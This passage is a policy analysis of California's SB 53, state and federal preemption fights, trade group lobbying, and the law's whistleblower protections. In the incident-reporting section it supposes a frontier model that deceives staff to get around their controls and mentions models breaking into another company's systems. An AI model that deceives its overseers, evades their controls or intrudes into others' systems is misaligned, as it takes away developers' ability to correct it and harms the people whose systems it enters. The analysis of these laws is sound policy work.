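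These results are weak evidence of what voters think of preemption. Data centres were a much bigger issue, and on the same day voters rejected them in 40 of 41 ballot measures. The spending is better evidence of the super PAC's priorities. The group put more money into defeating an author of the RAISE Act than into any other race, and it made no comparable effort over SB 53.

The trade groups' position is harder to establish. Many members of TechNet, CCIA and Chamber of Progress sell the same products in every state and would benefit from a single set of rules, but that doesn't show that the groups asked Congress to override SB 53. The closest any of them came in Sacramento to arguing for a federal standard on SB 53 was TechNet's suggestion that incident reporting might be suited to national coordination.

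### One incident under three state laws

Supporters of preemption often cite the number of state bills. Perault and Ramaswamy counted more than 1,000 state AI proposals in 2025, but they accepted that many state laws are legitimate attempts to police harmful uses. *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”* quotes Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, who warned that his own state's law would "create a complex compliance regime for all developers and deployers of AI". SB 53 covers far fewer companies than Colorado's law, so the complaint about Colorado does not show that SB 53 adds much to the burden.

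Suppose a large developer finds in February 2027 that its model, outside any test, has deceived staff to get around their controls and has materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. SB 53 gives the company 15 days to report this to California's Office of Emergency Services. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours for a critical incident and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, which takes effect at the same time.

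The company could write one account of the incident within 72 hours and send it to both New York and California, since nothing in SB 53 prevents an early report. It could probably also publish one safety framework for all three states, with as much detail as any of them requires. It would still need to track different deadlines and send its reports to different agencies.

From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to get an independent audit every year, the first such requirement in any state, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Developers cannot meet this requirement with a document they share across states. California removed a similar requirement from SB 53 before passing it, but a company that operates in both states will still have to pay for the Illinois audit. Illinois has in effect set the rule for the largest developers nationwide.

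Differing definitions could cause more trouble than differing deadlines. In 2026, California Attorney General Bonta opened an investigation into the "Hugging Face incident", one of several incidents involving OpenAI's models (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). If a model breaks into another company's systems and nobody is hurt, SB 53 will usually require a report only if the model deceived its developer in a way that materially raised catastrophic risk. If another state defined an incident more broadly, the developer would have to report the same event there but not in California. Lawyers would have to check each state's definition before the shortest deadline passed.

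This cost is real but probably small for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. Andreessen Horowitz has not put a figure on it. The largest estimate Perault and Ramaswamy cited was possibly hundreds of millions of dollars a year, but it came from a legislative committee's analysis of a different California bill, AB 1018, and covered costs to local government agencies.

A commentary in Fortune (2026) replied that fear of a patchwork "bears little resemblance to reality", because the states that have acted are becoming national standard-setters. The similarities between the three laws support this. Supporters of preemption can answer that Illinois has gone further than California, and that no state has to follow the others next time. Congress could address that by setting common definitions and a single reporting form, while leaving the states their other powers. This would be closer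 to its usual practice, since Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that Congress rarely preempts a whole policy area and tends to divide responsibility with the states.

### The China argument

Andreessen Horowitz also wrote that patchworks of state laws "have the power to cripple Little Tech" and to hinder American efforts to compete with other countries. The Trump administration makes a similar argument about China. For that argument to apply to SB 53, the law would have to delay American developers long enough to make a difference, and China would have to gain from the delay.

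There is little sign that SB 53 has slowed AI developers. Leading American developers have kept releasing frontier models since the law took effect in January 2026, and the largest were already publishing most of what it requires, as Anthropic told the legislature. Leading developers might have moved faster without the law, but Andreessen Horowitz has not offered any measurement of a delay.

Any delay is also likely to be short, because SB 53 does not require developers to get approval before releasing a model, and its reports take staff time but do not stop a release. The best reply is that the work adds up, and a dozen states with separate audits and definitions could take up engineers' time in a way that one disclosure law does not. That argument is about future laws, and an estimate of how much time the existing ones take would make it stronger.

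Whether China would benefit depends partly on its developers' access to computing power, which appears to be a much larger constraint than anything in SB 53. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work.

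This comparison covers two sites, not two countries, and a lead in computing power does not guarantee an equal lead in models. The best downloadable Chinese models are only some months behind the American frontier. With a gap that narrow, supporters of preemption can reasonably say that even a modest delay would matter, but they would still have to show that state disclosure rules cause one.

Either of the federal bills could delay an American developer more than SB 53 does. The Senate proposal would let the government block a model's release, and the House draft would require audits twice a year. If the priority is to move faster than China, what the federal standard requires matters at least as much as whether it replaces state law.

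## Whether any of them treated the whistleblower provisions differently

The whistleblower provisions are the oldest part of SB 53, and they drew little opposition when they made up most of the bill. By September 2025, TechNet and CCIA were calling them unnecessary, although Wiener had just amended them to exclude contractors, which was more than the two groups had requested.

### What the provisions do

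The whistleblower provisions apply to every frontier developer, including those with less than $500 million in revenue, but they protect few people. The enacted text, archived by AGORA, defines a covered employee as one responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The definition includes a researcher who tests models for dangerous capabilities, but excludes contractors and probably also an engineer who notices a danger while working on something else.

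A covered employee may report that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. They may also report that the developer has broken SB 53's rules, for example by ignoring its own safety framework. In both cases the employee must have reasonable cause to believe what they report, so the law also protects someone who makes a reasonable mistake.

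The report must go to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who can investigate or fix the problem. The list does not include journalists or the Office of Emergency Services, even though developers must send their own incident reports to that office.

Unlike the rest of the law, the whistleblower provisions cover dangers from any general-purpose model that a frontier developer makes, including models below the computing threshold. Wiener pointed this out at the September hearing, according to the CalMatters transcript.

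Large frontier developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports, which require only a good-faith belief from the employee. The company must update the employee who made the report each month on its investigation and share the reports with its officers and directors every quarter, except with anyone a report accuses of wrongdoing.

An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. The employee must show that the report was, more likely than not, a contributing factor in the dismissal or other punishment. The company then has to prove, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same thing anyway for legitimate reasons. A court can order the company to stop the retaliation during the case, and can award attorney's fees to an employee who wins. SB 53's $1 million civil penalty does not cover retaliation, so enforcement depends largely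 on employees being willing to sue.

### How the trade groups' position changed

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 8 April, recorded no timely opposition. At that point the bill contained only the whistleblower protections and CalCompute. It protected employees who reported a "critical risk" (an earlier version of catastrophic risk) or false statements by a developer about how it managed such risks. The full Senate later passed the bill 37 to 0.

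The bill still had the same subject on 1 July, when the Assembly Judiciary Committee (2025) listed it on its agenda as "CalCompute: foundation models: whistleblowers". The committee, which was responsible for the whistleblower provisions, approved the bill 12 to 0. Wiener added the disclosure rules a week later, and the trade groups sent their opposition letters after that.

This sequence suggests that the trade groups began opposing the bill more because of the disclosure rules than the whistleblower protections. They may still have disliked the protections. Trade groups may ignore a bill that looks cheap to comply with, and the Senate committee's record would not include a late letter or a private conversation.

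Chamber of Progress may have objected to the bill before July, when the term "critical risk" mattered only to the whistleblower provisions. In its July letter, reprinted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the group wrote that replacing "critical risk" with "catastrophic risk" had not fixed the underlying problem. But it asked legislators to oppose the bill "based on its recent amendments", which suggests it objected mainly to the disclosure rules.

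Chamber of Progress commented directly on whistleblowers only once in its letter, when it complained that the definition of catastrophic risk left room for "subjective interpretation by whistleblowers or regulators". The whole bill relied on that definition. The group did not ask legislators to remove the whistleblower protections or change who qualified for them.

In July, TechNet, CCIA and the California Chamber of Commerce wanted stronger safeguards against abuse of the whistleblower protections, because a report could expose a developer's trade secrets or damage its reputation. They worried that the protections could cover anyone who worked on testing or on trust and safety, and said they were still exploring ways to reduce the risk.

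They also objected to the bill's definition of "employee", which included contractors, freelancers, unpaid advisers and board members. They worried that if one law called contractors employees, a contractor might use it to claim an employee's rights under other laws. They suggested that Wiener keep contractors protected by using the term "covered person" instead, defined to include both employees and contractors.

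In early September Wiener limited the whistleblower protections to employees in safety roles, which excluded contractors. He also deleted a rule that stopped developers from silencing outside firms that assess catastrophic risk. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the final version would not protect auditors or red-teamers (outside experts who attack a model to find its weaknesses).

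The joint signatories had proposed changes to the whistleblower provisions in July, but they went further in their September letter. They argued that the bill needlessly rewrote California's whistleblower law for a single industry, which would set a poor precedent and cause confusion. They also wanted a "brightline threshold" for what employees could report, because researchers often disagree about which experiments are risky.

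One of their arguments contradicted another. They cited protection for reports of "substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety" as evidence that existing federal law was good enough, then a few sentences later called the phrase "specific and substantial danger to public health or safety" inherently subjective.

The concern about abuse was more reasonable, but the law limits the damage a report can do. It protects employees only when they report to the authorities or within the company, and California exempts those reports from its public records law. The Attorney General must also consider trade secrets before passing a report to another part of government.

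None of the three groups mentioned whistleblowers when they testified on 11 September. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said at the hearing that the provisions would help well-meaning people inside AI companies to come forward.

### Whether existing law was enough

The joint signatories relied on California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, and on two other statutes they named. Section 1102.5 protects employees in every industry who have reasonable cause to believe they are reporting a violation of the law.

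The signatories saw this link to illegal conduct as an advantage because it makes clear which reports qualify. Newsom's working group had identified it as a weakness, because a company could release a model without following its own safety policy, which might be dangerous, without breaking any law. The group suggested that legislators consider also protecting good-faith reports of risk.

The two other statutes do little to fill this gap. Section 6310 of the Labor Code protects employees who complain about unsafe working conditions. It would help someone who reported faulty wiring in a data centre, but an AI model that could help a stranger build a weapon is not normally a workplace hazard. The main whistleblower section of the federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects people who report fraud at publicly traded companies. The act has no general protection for people who report dangers to public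 health, so the signatories described it inaccurately.

Their argument about duplication was stronger. Section 1102.5 already offers almost the same remedies as SB 53, including attorney's fees and court orders against retaliation, and it shifts the burden of proof in the same way. It also protects all employees, and SB 53 expressly preserves their right to use it to report violations of the act. So once California made safety frameworks binding, an employee who reported a breach could rely on the general law.

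SB 53 adds protection for reports of catastrophic dangers that break no law. It also adds the anonymous channel and a duty to tell covered employees about their rights, but all these additions help only a small group of people. The signatories' claim that current law already covered AI safety was wrong for the kind of case the working group had described.

California could have closed the gap for every industry, which would also have answered the complaint about special treatment. New York's general whistleblower law already protects employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. According to the San Francisco Public Press, New York will rely on that law, rather than a separate rule, to protect AI workers.

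### The Public Press investigation

The San Francisco Public Press, a nonprofit news outlet, investigated how the whistleblower provisions became narrower. It found that dozens of lines of the bill changed between 2 and 5 September, and tried to find out who had requested the changes. Wiener said he could not recall the details. The Senate Rules Committee released organisations' letters to other committees, but no direct communications with Wiener or his staff.

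Sunny Gandhi of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, told the San Francisco Public Press that AI companies had pressed Wiener's team about the harm whistleblowers could do by revealing proprietary information. Wiener's office confirmed that he had talked with TechNet before the vote and that Anthropic had provided "technical assistance". This evidence makes industry influence likely, but it does not show who asked for the removal of contractors.

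The outlet also reported that employees are usually protected only after someone has been hurt, with an exception for those who predict a catastrophe. A table in the article went further, listing workers under SB 53 as "not protected" before harm occurs.

The statute does not support this. The outlet appears to have confused two definitions. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, but in the whistleblower provisions that term only helps define who counts as a covered employee. A covered employee may report a danger from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a "foreseeable and material risk". A risk of this kind exists before anyone is hurt. The employee can also report a violation of SB 53 that has harmed nobody, such as a missing transparency report.

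Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, an advocacy group, told the outlet that whistleblowers would need a "crystal ball" to prove how much damage a risk would cause. She was right that the threshold is high, though an employee needs reasonable cause rather than proof. SB 53 does not protect an employee who reports a belief that a model could kill 20 people, for example, unless the company has broken one of the act's rules.

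The investigation has stronger evidence about who lost protection. SB 1047 would have covered contractors, advisers and board members. The outlet found that federal whistleblower laws for the aviation, car and rail industries also protect contractors. This matters in AI because, according to the article, contractors often outnumber employees.

The article also raised the issue of employees' shares. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, told a US Senate hearing in 2024 that departing staff could lose all their shares unless they signed an agreement not to criticise the company. According to the article, SB 53 does not address this practice. The act does not mention shares, but it bans any contract that prevents a covered employee from making a protected report. A court could apply that ban to an agreement that threatened someone's shares if they went to the Attorney General. The ban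 would not help an employee who wanted to criticise the company in public.

### Andreessen Horowitz and Leading the Future

There is much less evidence about the other two organisations. The San Francisco Public Press mentioned them mainly in connection with New York and attributed no view on whistleblowers to either. It reported that Leading the Future and OpenAI had lobbied New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, to align the RAISE Act with SB 53.

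That lobbying makes it less clear that Leading the Future wanted to eliminate SB 53 in particular, since a group that asks another state to copy a law presumably finds it tolerable, at least compared with the alternative. New York's original bill, the RAISE Act, protected contractors as well as employees, so copying SB 53 would have protected fewer workers. But the bill also had higher penalties and shorter deadlines than SB 53, and these may have mattered more to the super PAC.

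Andreessen Horowitz's federal roadmap also leaves unclear whether the firm treated the whistleblower provisions differently. It assigns the regulation of model development to Congress and of harmful uses to the states, and a rule about how developers treat their staff does not fit neatly into either category.

### Whether the provisions would survive preemption

SB 53's whistleblower provisions are in California's Labor Code, but they cover only frontier developers. A savings clause for generally applicable laws would therefore protect section 1102.5, the state's general whistleblower law, but probably not SB 53's provisions.

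The whistleblower provisions might also survive because the draft Great American AI Act targets state laws on the development of AI models. California could argue that a ban on retaliation regulates how employers treat their staff and leaves them free to develop models as they like. A developer could reply that the provisions apply only to companies that train frontier models and exist only because of the risks of that training. The moratorium that the House passed in May 2025 raised a similar question because it covered state laws regulating AI models and systems.

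In his December 2025 order, President Trump asked for a preemption proposal that would spare state laws on child safety, data centre infrastructure and state governments' own use of AI. He allowed for other exemptions but did not mention whistleblowing.

Even a savings clause that named whistleblower protections might preserve less than it seemed to. Suppose a large frontier developer promises in its published framework to test every new model for its ability to help make biological weapons, then releases a model without running the test. A safety employee reports this to the Attorney General.

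With SB 53 intact, the company must follow its framework, so skipping the test is a violation, and the employee may report it without showing that the model is dangerous. An engineer outside the safety team could report the same violation and rely on section 1102.5.

If Congress displaced SB 53's disclosure duties but spared its whistleblower provisions, California could no longer enforce the framework, which would become a voluntary promise. The employee would still have the right to report violations of SB 53, but there would probably be none to report. The employee would have to argue that releasing this model without the test posed a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. That argument could work if an earlier model had come close to giving expert-level help with a weapon, but it would be much harder to make if every earlier model had passed easily.

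The engineer would be worse off. Section 1102.5 would still be in force, since it covers all industries, but it protects only reports of legal violations. If Congress removed the duty to follow the framework, failing to follow it would no longer be a violation, and the engineer's report would lose its protection.

If Congress displaced all of SB 53, the safety employee would be in the same position as the engineer, and the company would no longer have to provide an anonymous reporting channel.

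| | SB 53 intact | Only the whistleblower provisions survive | All of SB 53 displaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the safety employee safely report the skipped test? | Yes | Only if the release poses a catastrophic danger or breaks another law | Only if it breaks another law |
| Can the engineer? | Yes, under section 1102.5 | Only if it breaks another law | Only if it breaks another law |
| Must the company provide an anonymous channel? | Yes | Yes | No |

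"Another law" could include consumer protection law. If the company had told customers that it ran the test, it might have deceived them, and section 1102.5 would protect an employee who reported that. The case would be weaker if the company had skipped the test and said nothing about it.

Section 1102.5 covers violations of federal as well as state law, so it could also apply to a new federal law. If Congress required developers to follow their published frameworks, section 1102.5 would protect both the safety employee and the engineer if they reported the skipped test, even without SB 53. Under a moratorium with no federal standard, they would have no such requirement to cite.

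Congress could also protect AI workers directly through the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025. The bill would protect people who report a company's failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger from AI, even if the company had broken no law. TechNet, CCIA and the California Chamber of Commerce argued in their September letter that federal law already protected AI whistleblowers, but the parts of the letter that the committee printed do not mention the bill. To be protected under Grassley's bill, an employee who reported the skipped test would still have to connect it to a danger, but that danger would not have to threaten more than 50 people or $1 billion in property.
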